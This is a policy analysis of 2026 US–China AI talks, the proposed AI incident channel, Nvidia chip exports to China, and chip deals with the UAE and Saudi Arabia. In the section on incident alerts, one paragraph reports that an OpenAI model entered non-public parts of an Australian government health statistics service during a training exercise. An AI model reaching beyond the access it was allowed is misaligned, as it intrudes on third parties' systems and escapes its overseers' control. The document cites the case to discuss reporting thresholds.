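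The same summit produced an arrangement to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and a two-month extension of the trade truce. Neither government's published wording makes the AI commitments conditional on these trade measures. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". In the Associated Press's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, interpreted the emphasis on working-level contacts as an attempt to make stability more durable than the two leaders' personal diplomacy could.

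### How an incident channel would work

Bessent has described the channel as a direct way for either government to warn the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models. A company or agency would first have to notice the incident, and its government would have to learn of it and judge it serious enough to report. Officials on the other side would then have to confirm that the warning was genuine and get it to people who could act on it.

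The idea of an AI hotline predates the summits. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, posted by christian.r in 2024, argued for one because advanced civilian models may pose catastrophic risks. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that several commentators have since compared the planned channel to the Cold War "red telephone". That line, which Washington and Moscow opened in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis, was actually a teleprinter link that carried any message the leaders chose to send.

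A closer model is the agreement on nuclear accidents that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1971. It required each side to report specified events, including any accidental or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of nuclear war. It also required the weapon's owner to try immediately to make it harmless. Both governments therefore knew in advance which events required a message and what the sender would be doing about them.

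Washington and Beijing have published nothing comparable for AI. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) lists the open questions: who will staff the channel, which incidents call for an alert, and how each side should respond to one. It also cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

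A recent case shows how hard it is to set the threshold for an alert. OpenAI disclosed that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. The company found no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records. If the service had been Chinese, the slight harm would have been an argument against an alert. But Chinese security officials who found an American model inside a government system would have had good reason to suspect espionage, which is a strong argument for one. A threshold based on damage would exclude such a case, while one based on how the event might look to the other side would include it.

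A low threshold also has drawbacks. A rival learns something from each alert about what a model can do, how its developer lost control of it, or which systems are weak. Companies may be reluctant to tell their own government about a failure if they expect officials to pass the information to the other government.

The choice of staff matters because a channel works only if someone answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defence minister, and China declined. Treasury officials have led the American work on the AI channel, but an alert about a runaway cyberattack would require specialists who understood the model and a superior who could order a response within hours. A diplomat could pass on the alert but might not understand the model or have the authority to order a response.

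### Why an alert might not be believed

Even a prompt alert helps only if the recipient trusts it. Suppose, for illustration, that Chinese officials discover an American model in the network of a power company and put the chance that Washington sent it deliberately at 20%. They believe that Washington would report a real accident 80% of the time, and would pass off a deliberate attack as an accident 20% of the time. The probability that the intrusion was deliberate, given an alert, is then

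(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 6%.

The alert has cut the suspicion from 20% to 6%. If they instead believe that Washington would send the same message in either case, the suspicion stays at 20%.

Silence also carries information once a channel exists. With the original numbers, if no alert arrives, the suspicion rises to 50%:

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 50%.

A vague threshold for reporting intrusions could do harm. If American officials judge an intrusion too minor to report but their Chinese counterparts expect a report, the Chinese will draw the wrong conclusion from hearing nothing.

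Washington could make its alerts more credible by including information that an attacker would want to keep secret. It could report an intrusion before the victim noticed it, or explain how to shut the model out. Sharing these details would ruin a deliberate operation, so doing so suggests that the intrusion was an accident. But the details may also reveal how the model works, so governments will hesitate to include them. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow cited by EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited exchanges of technical information that leave out sensitive details, though he warns that distrust could slow even those.

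### Shenzhen: what did the leaders agree?

Bessent set out American hopes for the dialogue in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them subject to human judgement. China's public summary of the September agreement listed neither subject.

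Trump and Xi then met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports several versions of it from Bessent: that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", that the technology should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that humans must be involved before either side launches a major military operation.

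A rule requiring human involvement in any military decision would restrict much more than one covering only major operations. Some warships carry guns that, in automatic mode, detect an incoming missile and fire at it faster than a person could approve each shot. The broader rule would forbid using that mode, which the narrower rule would allow. The broader rule would also go beyond the Pentagon's 2023 policy, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a person to approve every attack. Few commanders would want software to start a major operation on its own, so the narrower rule would change little, and a general's order to start one would count as human involvement even if machines then chose every target.

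In the Chinese account, Xinhua's Russian-language report *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to coordinate more closely, prevent risks from AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. That remark is consistent with Bessent's account but does not mention armed forces or weapons. Xi may have endorsed the military pledge at the meeting, or Bessent may have turned a general statement of principle into a specific one. More than a week later, Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

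As of early December, there seem to be no reports that the dialogue met separately in November, though the Shenzhen summit may have served the purpose. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Their main business is trade, since their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The United States, which is hosting the summit, has asked the G20 not to govern AI.

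### What should the talks aim for?

MacCarthy and Schonander think the talks will do the most good if the two governments don't bargain. They want officials and technical experts to meet regularly and share how they find, test for and reduce a short list of risks. The list includes cyberattacks, help with making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors such as faulty code that could badly damage critical infrastructure. Each government would then act on what it had learned as it saw fit, without adopting a safety test or slowing its development on condition that the other did the same. They call this approach "parallel", a term they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank.

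They would therefore keep chips, open-source policy and access to American models out of the talks. They argue that if American officials used a safety meeting to press China to stop releasing open models, China would see this as an attempt to hold back its industry. The history of the talks supports this point, since China's demand for chips had helped make the Geneva talks fail. Singer also rejects trading chips for safety promises.

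The analyst Paul Triolo has proposed a more ambitious arrangement, a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines on matters such as AI-enabled cyber operations and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander thought in July that this was too much to expect, though they suggested that each side might contact the other when something urgent happened. Their forecast has held up well, since the governments agreed on a channel in September but have announced no red lines for its use.

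Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants the talks to produce actual limits. In the passages that MacCarthy and Schonander quote, his goals include agreements that would probably place "some constraints on China's development of AI", along with "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". He would keep export controls out of the talks and tighten them to preserve the American lead. Of the approaches discussed here, only his could directly slow the development of dangerous systems. China's reasons for agreeing are much less clear. If the United States offered no chips, promised only modest limits on itself and kept widening its lead, China's benefit would have to come almost entirely from greater safety. Both sides would also need a way to check compliance with the limits, and the talks have not produced one.

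Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, supports the dialogue, but wrote after the Washington summit that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme of control", as Stan reports. Trump took a similar position in Shenzhen, where he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). China's foreign ministry, by contrast, says it wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI and treats the talks with Washington as one route among others, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

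MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, disagree with Kratsios less than the language on both sides suggests. Like him, they want to keep any wider forum free of regulatory powers, and comparing safety tests would not give anyone authority over either government. McGuire's limits would not amount to global governance if only two countries accepted them, but they would conflict with the reluctance Trump voiced in September to add guardrails that might weaken American leadership. American policy therefore leaves room for the two countries to exchange methods, but at present very little for mutual limits.

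### What talks can secure without verification

Shared testing methods are the most promising result. If American experts show Chinese ones a better way to find out whether a model can help make a pathogen, Chinese developers gain from using it regardless of what American companies do, so the exchange doesn't need an inspector to enforce it. Singer suggests that the two sides compare how they organise red teams, which try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the weakness. He would withhold the prompts that extract sensitive data from a model, and specialist knowledge in fields such as biology, because both could help an attacker. He also wants the American government to work with AI companies to avoid giving away secrets.

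Sharing a test method does not show either country whether the other has used it or acted on the result. Either country could learn a test from the other's experts, run it on a new model, get an alarming result and release the model anyway. An exchange of methods therefore helps a government that already wants to be careful more than it restrains one that does not.

Talks can also reduce misunderstandings, even before the incident channel is working. Officials who meet regularly learn whom to call and what the other side means by its terms. American and Chinese officials still have to reconcile two names for the technology.

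Promises that each side would keep anyway are worth having, but they last only as long as the interests behind them. Commanders today prefer to keep people in charge of major operations because they want their forces to follow orders and do not fully trust the software. If armies that let machines decide began to beat armies that wait for human approval, the gain from breaking the Shenzhen pledge would be well above zero, and each side would worry that the other had already broken it. By the formula used for Lima, the pledge would then need a real chance that violations would be detected, which the talks have not provided.

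Without verification, neither government can show that it is keeping such a pledge, and rules on AI weapons are among the hardest to check. An American visitor could watch a Chinese officer approve a strike during an exercise and still not know whether the software would wait for that approval in a war. Public statements are also weak evidence, because a government would make them whether or not it meant to comply.

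The talks have not slowed development either. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department moved to tighten limits on China's access to advanced chips. The day after the meeting, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Parallel exchanges could still affect the pace if they persuaded each government that some system was too dangerous to build, whatever its rival did. They cannot help when a government would stop only if its rival stopped too, as in Gan's prisoner's dilemma. Such a government needs a conditional promise and a way to verify it, and MacCarthy and Schonander deliberately leave conditional promises out.

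## Selling American AI chips to China

The official talks on AI did not cover chips, which the United States was selling to China on separate terms. Between April 2025 and November 2026, it blocked, allowed and restricted access to chips from Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's advanced AI chips. In return for access, it sought money and trade concessions but no promise about AI safety. The sales still give some idea of how much Beijing values American computing power, which turned out to be less than China's chip shortage would suggest.

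### From the H20 to the H200

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia designed the H20 chip to stay within the limits, making it slow at training models but good at running finished ones. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence to export it to China, which stopped sales. In July the administration reversed that decision, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

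By then Chinese officials had begun to discourage purchases. On 31 July the country's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had hidden features for tracking it or shutting it down. By late September the regulator had again told Chinese companies not to buy Nvidia's chips, according to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*.

On 8 December 2025, President Trump said that approved Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's H200 chip, with 25% of the revenue going to the US government. FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025) describes the H200 as nearly six times as powerful as the H20. Nvidia had already replaced it with a newer generation, Blackwell, but no Chinese chip was as good as the H200. According to *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026), the H200 has about 32% more processing power than China's best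 chip, Huawei's 910C, and 50% more memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data.

A rule issued in January 2026 let Chinese customers buy up to half as many H200s as Nvidia sold in the United States. Phillips-Robins and Tan estimate that this limit could allow sales of up to 2 million chips, and Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than that.

Few of the licensed chips reached China. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports". In late August Nvidia still forecast no data-centre revenue from China (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*). Sales then rose to $2.4 billion in the three months to 25 October, about 2% of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre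 revenue for the quarter. On 17 November the company's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said without giving a reason that it had stopped shipping the licensed chips to China and had no current plans to resume.

Chinese companies wanted more chips than their government let in. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, says Washington had approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each. Around 600,000 more were still in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports while it tried to reduce dependence on American technology.

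The figure of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At an assumed $30,000 each, the chips would be worth $18 billion, more than seven times the quarter's licensed sales. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of them as sold or the figure is too high.

Caution at Nvidia may also have contributed to the halt. *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026), from the Chinese business news outlet Caixin, reports that the new management was much more careful about the Chinese market after Jensen Huang, the long-time chief executive, resigned in November.

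### What Washington received

The H20 was part of a trade dispute between the US and China. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said in July 2025 that resuming sales was part of a deal over magnets made from rare earths, metals needed for motors and electronics. Caixin describes the April licence requirement as an important bargaining chip in the two countries' tariff dispute.

China supplies roughly 70% of the world's rare earths and had restricted their export in response to American tariffs. This turned export controls into what the Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* calls a "two-way leverage contest". The United States was therefore using H20 sales partly to regain supplies it could buy freely before the dispute.

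The US government asked for money in return for allowing H200 sales to China. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so the government could route them through the United States and charge a 25% tariff when they arrived. If customs officials valued the chips at their sale price, $2.4 billion of sales would bring in about $600 million, roughly what the federal government collects in an hour.

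The January rule also set security conditions on who could use the chips, barring military users, for example. The published terms did not require Chinese companies to test their models for dangerous abilities, report incidents or limit the size of their training runs. The administration said it aimed to win market share for American chipmakers and keep the American lead in hardware.

Nvidia had no reason to want its chip sales made conditional on a safety promise. A chipmaker gains from a sale whether or not its government gets anything for permitting it, and a demanding condition could lose it the customer. Norris (2021) notes in *Typology of Security Externalities Memo* that companies, not states, carry out most international trade, and that states pursue security goals by changing companies' incentives. In this case, the company also influenced the state, as Huang lobbied for months before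 Washington eased the rules on the H200. A government that means to trade chips for restraint has to resist pressure from its own industry to permit sales in exchange for less.

### The limits on rented chips

Chinese companies could use American chips without importing them. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, McGuire said that the Chinese developer DeepSeek could legally train its next model entirely on American cloud services. Other Chinese companies rented American chips in data centres in South-East Asia and elsewhere.

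The Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The rule also covers chips already abroad if their owner later resells them or changes their use. Data centres that were already providing that much computing power to such companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The department separately began to require licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because it feared that buyers there would pass them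 on to China.

The rule defines "significant" as more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. The threshold is therefore equivalent to about 760 H200s:

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760.

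That limit is much smaller than the 10,000 H200s that several Chinese companies each received in China. Operators cannot avoid it by splitting a customer's work between sites, because the rule adds together data centres that are networked to act as one.

The Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing limits (BIS 2026). It did not present the rule as a bargaining tool, but it said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it. The Treasury also leads the American side of the AI talks with China, so the same officials could link access to rented chips to progress in those talks.

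### The seller's dilemma

In his memo, Norris classifies the ways trade can affect another state's security. Trade may change how the state behaves (a transactional effect), strengthen its armed forces ("arming"), or strengthen its economy ("bolstering"), and he notes that one policy can do several of these. A state that sells chips in return for restraint wants the transactional effect, but the buyer can also use the chips to train military models and make its companies more competitive.

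Suppose the United States promises China 600,000 H200s in equal monthly shipments over a year. In return, China promises not to train any model with more than 10^27 FLOP. An H200 performs about 10^15 operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training, and a large run might achieve 40% of that. The table excludes the chips China already has and assumes that China could link all the new ones for a single run.

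| Months into the deal | H200s delivered | H200s still to come | Days needed for the forbidden run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 150,000 | 450,000 | 193 |
| 6 | 300,000 | 300,000 | 96 |
| 9 | 450,000 | 150,000 | 64 |
| 12 | 600,000 | 0 | 48 |

Each shipment would let China complete the forbidden run faster and leave it with less to lose by starting. Under the compliance formula, deterring cheating therefore requires a higher chance of detection. But inspectors become less likely to detect the run, because by the end of the year they have only 48 days to notice it instead of 193.

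The United States could promise further shipments after the first year, so that China always had something to lose. But the United States could not take back the chips it had already delivered, which might work for five years or more. McGuire says in the podcast that halting exports takes a few years to have an effect, while a provider can cut off rented computing power at once.

If China rented the 600,000 chips abroad and the owner discovered the forbidden run on the twentieth day, the owner could stop it before it was half finished. Discovery on the fiftieth day would be too late, because China could already have copied the finished weights. Sebastian Mallaby, the journalist who hosts the podcast, objects that a provider cannot cut off Chinese users who have rented through front companies if it does not know who they are.

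The effect on the wider competition depends on how many chips China already has. Phillips-Robins and Tan put the American lead in total computing power at roughly 10 to 1. If the United States had the equivalent of 10 million H200s and China had 1 million, another 600,000 for China would reduce the lead to about 6 to 1, and another 2 million would reduce it to about 3.3 to 1, assuming the American stock stayed the same.

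Estimates of Chinese production vary so widely that nobody can be sure how much 600,000 H200s would add to it. Using the 32% figure, the H200s are equivalent to about 790,000 of Huawei's 910Cs. The Trump administration estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis put the number at about 800,000. If all of those were 910Cs, the H200s in Hong Kong would represent about four years of Huawei's output by the first estimate and about one year by the second.

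Phillips-Robins and Tan would limit the damage by selling only chips that match the best China can make in quantity, and by selling few enough to keep the American lead at around 8 or 9 to 1. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, would stop sales whenever the lead falls below 10 to 1. Both plans would protect the lead better than the January rule, but they would weaken chips as an inducement. A chip no better than Huawei's is useful to China only because Huawei cannot make enough, and China would have little reason to accept serious limits on its AI in exchange for a few such chips.

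### Chips for safety

Singer uses "chips for safety" to mean a deal in which the United States eases its export controls and China commits to stronger AI safety measures. He argues that Washington should reject such a deal in 2026, as it did in 2024, and that a grand bargain to calm the whole AI competition is neither realistic nor desirable.

Mallaby is the best-known US-based advocate of considering the trade. He supported the export controls in 2023 but changed his mind after visiting Chinese AI companies and research institutes in 2026. In an interview with The Wire China that May, he said the controls had left China only about six months behind. He is more worried that criminals and terrorists will use powerful Chinese models that anyone can download.

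He therefore proposes that the two countries agree on a non-proliferation policy. Each government would review models before release, much as drug regulators review medicines, and neither would allow open release of the most dangerous ones. He argues that other countries would have to go along because none has a complete AI industry of its own. If China wanted looser chip controls in exchange, he would consider that a reasonable "sweetener", but he would not give up the controls unilaterally.

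The more the export controls hold China back, the more China would gain if Washington lifted them, but the more Washington would give up. The trade therefore makes sense only if China values the chips more than their sale harms the United States. China might, because its companies want chips to serve customers as well as to train new models. Mallaby also thinks Beijing sees the controls as an act of aggression, so lifting them might be worth more to it than the hardware alone. But he doesn't estimate either side's gain or loss.

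McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, argues instead against selling China the chips. He thinks China would use them to catch up and would probably not keep its side of the bargain, and he says its compliance would be impossible to verify. He estimates that the tighter controls he favours could widen the American lead from about eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. He argues that China would then fear American AI enough to want limits on it, and would also fear that the United States would use its superior models to detect any cheating.

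McGuire's plan depends on how Beijing reacts to falling further behind. Beijing might seek an agreement, or it might spend even more on its own chips, as it has done since the first controls. If the United States were two years ahead, it would also have less reason to accept limits on itself. Triolo, the analyst who proposed a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines, is quoted in Domino Theory warning that denying China technology will make technical safety talks harder. The November rule has been a small test of these predictions. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the day it took effect, so the new limits did not end the talks, but China did not agree to limit its AI.

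*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, questions whether chips are as powerful a bargaining tool as both men assume. It argues that smugglers get around the controls, that developers can get more out of weaker hardware with better algorithms, and that a country can benefit by putting AI to use quickly even if its models are not the best. Its main example is DeepSeek, which produced a highly competitive model despite the controls. The article recommends adding controls on who may use advanced models through the cloud and what they may ask the models to do.

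Chinese AI developers have adapted to the shortage of advanced chips, but it still limits them. DeepSeek has reported that a lack of advanced computing power makes it hard to improve its models, according to FDD, and McGuire says that Alibaba and others describe the same constraint. DeepSeek is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that Chinese developers can do without American chips. Despite this need, the Chinese government remains unwilling to import them freely.

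### When does a chip offer have leverage?

Norris's work also suggests when economic tools can change another state's behaviour. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay, draws three conditions from it. The state applying pressure must need the trade less than its target does, the target must be unable to buy the same thing elsewhere at a similar price, and the demand must be small enough for the target to accept. These conditions apply to threats to cut off trade, but they also fit an offer to open it, since a buyer that refuses goes without the same goods.

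Based on chip figures alone, China needs the trade much more than the United States does. Even in its best quarter under the H200 policy, Nvidia earned only about 2% of its data-centre revenue from licensed sales to China, and American companies would have bought more chips. But Washington could not use this advantage without risking its supply of rare earths, which China could withhold in response to a cut-off.

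China also lacks a full substitute for American chips. McGuire estimates that Huawei will make only about 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even on generous assumptions. He says Nvidia's best chip is about five times as good as Huawei's, and that on Huawei's own plans the gap will grow to seventeen times in two years. Until November, Chinese companies could make up some of the shortfall by renting computing power abroad, and smuggled chips covered another part. The new rule removes some of this supply, which should make legal access more valuable.

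Beijing nevertheless left hundreds of thousands of H200s in Hong Kong. The Chinese government values independence from American technology, and companies that were short of chips could not overrule its decision. Xi's officials may also have been waiting for better chips, since Washington had not agreed to sell more advanced designs such as Nvidia's B30A. In either case, a government that refuses chips its companies would pay cash for is unlikely to accept serious limits on its AI to get them.

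Whether China could accept a deal depends on what Washington asks for in return. Promising to stay permanently behind in AI would be too large a concession, because China has made self-sufficiency in advanced technology a national goal. Promising to test models before release would be a much smaller concession, and promising to keep the most dangerous models private might be too. One Chinese chief executive told Mallaby he was unsure how long his company could go on releasing its models openly.

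A promise that is easy for China to make, however, may be one it would have made for its own reasons. Mallaby expects Beijing to restrict models with strong hacking abilities because they would threaten its own networks, so the United States would be selling chips in exchange for restrictions it could have had anyway. He answers that China might restrict such models at home but still let companies release them abroad, where they would mainly disrupt Western networks. If so, the United States should ask for a ban on release abroad in exchange for the chips, and outsiders could at least see whether a model had appeared for download.

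The compliance formula also implies that the seller must be able to stop supply if the buyer breaks its promise, and that the buyer must expect supply to continue if it keeps it. Washington has shown that it can stop future shipments, though it cannot take back chips it has already delivered. It has done much less to show that it will keep supplying a buyer that complies. American policy on chips for China changed direction in April, July and December 2025 and tightened again in November 2026, and none of these changes was a response to China's conduct on AI safety. A Chinese planner who expected the next change to be just as sudden would reasonably buy a few chips and keep investing in Huawei.

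Rented computing power suits this condition best. Under the November rule, Washington could license a data centre in a third country to serve Chinese companies for as long as China kept a stated promise. If China broke the promise, Washington could have the operator cut those companies off within hours. Beijing would therefore be relying on machines that a rival could switch off at any moment. China's regulator had raised the same fear about the H20 when it asked Nvidia whether the chip could be shut down remotely.

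## American chips for the Gulf states

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have accepted the kind of dependence on American computing power that China resists. Since 2024 the United States has allowed them to buy advanced AI chips. In return, the UAE's main AI company has removed Chinese equipment and accepted security rules, and both governments have promised to invest in the United States. This is the clearest existing trade of compute for commitments, but the commitments concern who receives and uses the chips, and no published term limits the models that either country may train.

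Both countries have money, land and cheap energy, which American AI companies need, and both want new industries to reduce their reliance on oil. The US government worried that chips sold to the Gulf would end up in China, or that Chinese companies would use them remotely. Since late 2023 it has required licences for exports of advanced chips to both countries.

### Microsoft and G42

In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42, an Abu Dhabi company that the UAE government effectively controls, in return for a minority stake and a board seat. G42 agreed to run its AI services on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. American officials were worried about G42's past links with Chinese companies such as Huawei, so the deal came with an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement". *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025) explains that, despite its name, this is a binding contract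 between the two companies, negotiated with input from both governments.

The contract commits the companies to follow American export law, raise security standards and prevent the diversion of Microsoft's technology. A joint committee is supposed to review compliance every quarter. The contract provides for financial penalties, and Microsoft can seek remedies through arbitration in London rather than in the UAE's courts. The companies have not released the text. Microsoft has said that G42 must check its customers' identities and exclude Chinese ones.

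G42 also removed Huawei equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese technology companies, which the contract did not require. Chavez classifies these steps as voluntary, so G42 could apparently reverse them without breaching the contract, though it would risk losing access to American chips.

After these commitments, in September 2024, the US government approved chip exports to a facility that Microsoft operates in the UAE, with restrictions on who could use the chips. The contract seems to cover only the systems that Microsoft runs inside G42's data centres, not G42's other AI projects.

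### The tier rule

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration tried to replace such one-off bargains with a general system. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners could buy chips almost freely, while China and other countries under American arms embargoes remained shut out. The rest, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, faced a cap. For most of them it was 790 million units of total processing performance through 2027, which is equivalent to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H200s:

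790,000,000 / 15,800 = 50,000.

A government could double its cap by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls and security. American cloud companies that met security standards could exceed the cap, but could put no more than 7% of their AI computing power in any one middle-tier country. The rule offered these same published terms to more than 100 countries.

The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, the day Trump arrived in Saudi Arabia, that it would not enforce the rule. It did not formally repeal the rule until November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) confirms that the government never enforced it, so nobody can say whether the caps would have worked. *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that relying too heavily on restrictions drives partners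 towards other suppliers.

### What the 2025 deals promised

During Trump's tour, the UAE and the United States announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which would be the largest outside the United States. G42 is building the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and other companies. Under a preliminary agreement, the UAE could reportedly import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips a year. About 100,000 would go to G42 and 400,000 to American companies operating in the country. G42 alone would receive twice as many chips each year as the tier rule's standard cap allowed the whole country over three years.

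In Saudi Arabia the main buyer is Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. The Saudi deals were mostly agreements between companies, which CNAS values at more than $80 billion. As of October 2025, Chavez had found no Saudi counterpart to the Microsoft–G42 contract or to the framework between the American and Emirati governments.

The United States licensed far fewer chips than Humain planned to buy. On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. It has not published those requirements in detail. Earlier that day Humain had said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, according to *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026).

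| Buyer | Planned | Licensed | Delivered or scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, in the UAE | Part of the 400,000 a year for American companies | Equivalent of 60,400 more A100s (September 2025) | Equivalent of 21,500 A100s by late 2025 |
| G42 | 100,000 a year (reported) | Up to 35,000 GB300s; no licence needed since July 2026 | No published count |
| Humain | 600,000 | Up to 35,000 GB300s | About 27,000 Nvidia chips scheduled from late 2026; some AMD chips running |

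Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, gave the company's figures in equivalents of the A100, an old chip. A GB300 is at least eight times as fast, so the 60,400 A100 equivalents amount to fewer than 10,000 GB300s.

Saudi Arabia's Humain placed an order with Nvidia in October 2026 that is less than 5% of its 600,000-chip plan. The order would provide 84 megawatts of computing capacity, including 50 for an unnamed American customer (The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan*, 2026). The clearest sign that chips have reached Saudi Arabia is a system that uses chips from AMD, an American competitor of Nvidia. TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that the system was serving customers by the end of August.

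### What the war changed

The war on Iran that began in February 2026 improved the UAE's access to chips and made its data centres a target. On 10 July, the Commerce Department issued a rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), that lets UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, receive advanced AI chips without a licence. The exemption also covers G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon. Other companies in the UAE still need a licence or the department's approval, and Saudi Arabia received no such exemption.

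The rule cites the UAE's "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, as well as Emirati investment, trade and export controls. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* calls the exemption a reward, which seems fair. If so, Washington was using chips to reward military support as well as the protection of technology.

In March, Iranian missiles and drones damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate as a target, with a map showing it beside an air base that hosts American aircraft (Stan, 2026, *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*). Officials are planning to spread most of the campus across the country and put some of it underground, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Reuters could not establish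 whether the government had approved the plan.

By 8 December, G42's data-centre company had finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts (Nagraj, *UAE–US AI Campus*, 2026) and was starting to commission them (Telecompaper, *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*). At the ratio of chips to power in Humain's order, the buildings could hold about 64,000 chips. The chips covered by G42's 2025 licence would have filled just over half of that capacity.

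Dispersing the campus would protect it from missiles but make it harder to inspect. An American official could visit one large site and count its chips in a few days. Many smaller sites would take longer, and the UAE would have good reason to keep their locations secret. Officials are also considering putting military data centres inside mountains, where they would be least willing to admit foreign inspectors.

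### What the Gulf side gave

| Commitment | What the public knows | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| G42's security rules and customer checks for Microsoft's technology | Microsoft's description; text unpublished | A contract between companies |
| G42's removal of Huawei equipment and sale of Chinese holdings | Public statements and press reports | None; voluntary |
| The UAE's promise to align its technology protections with American ones | Announced in outline | A political commitment |
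| Emirati investment in American data centres as large and powerful as those in the UAE | Announced by the White House | A political commitment |
| Saudi investment of $600 billion in the United States | Announced by the White House | A political commitment |
| Bans on Chinese technology and staff, with logs, audits and American inspections | Reported as expected licence conditions | Binding under American law if in the licences |
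| No large-scale computing for Chinese companies without a licence | Published rule, November 2026 | Binding under American law |

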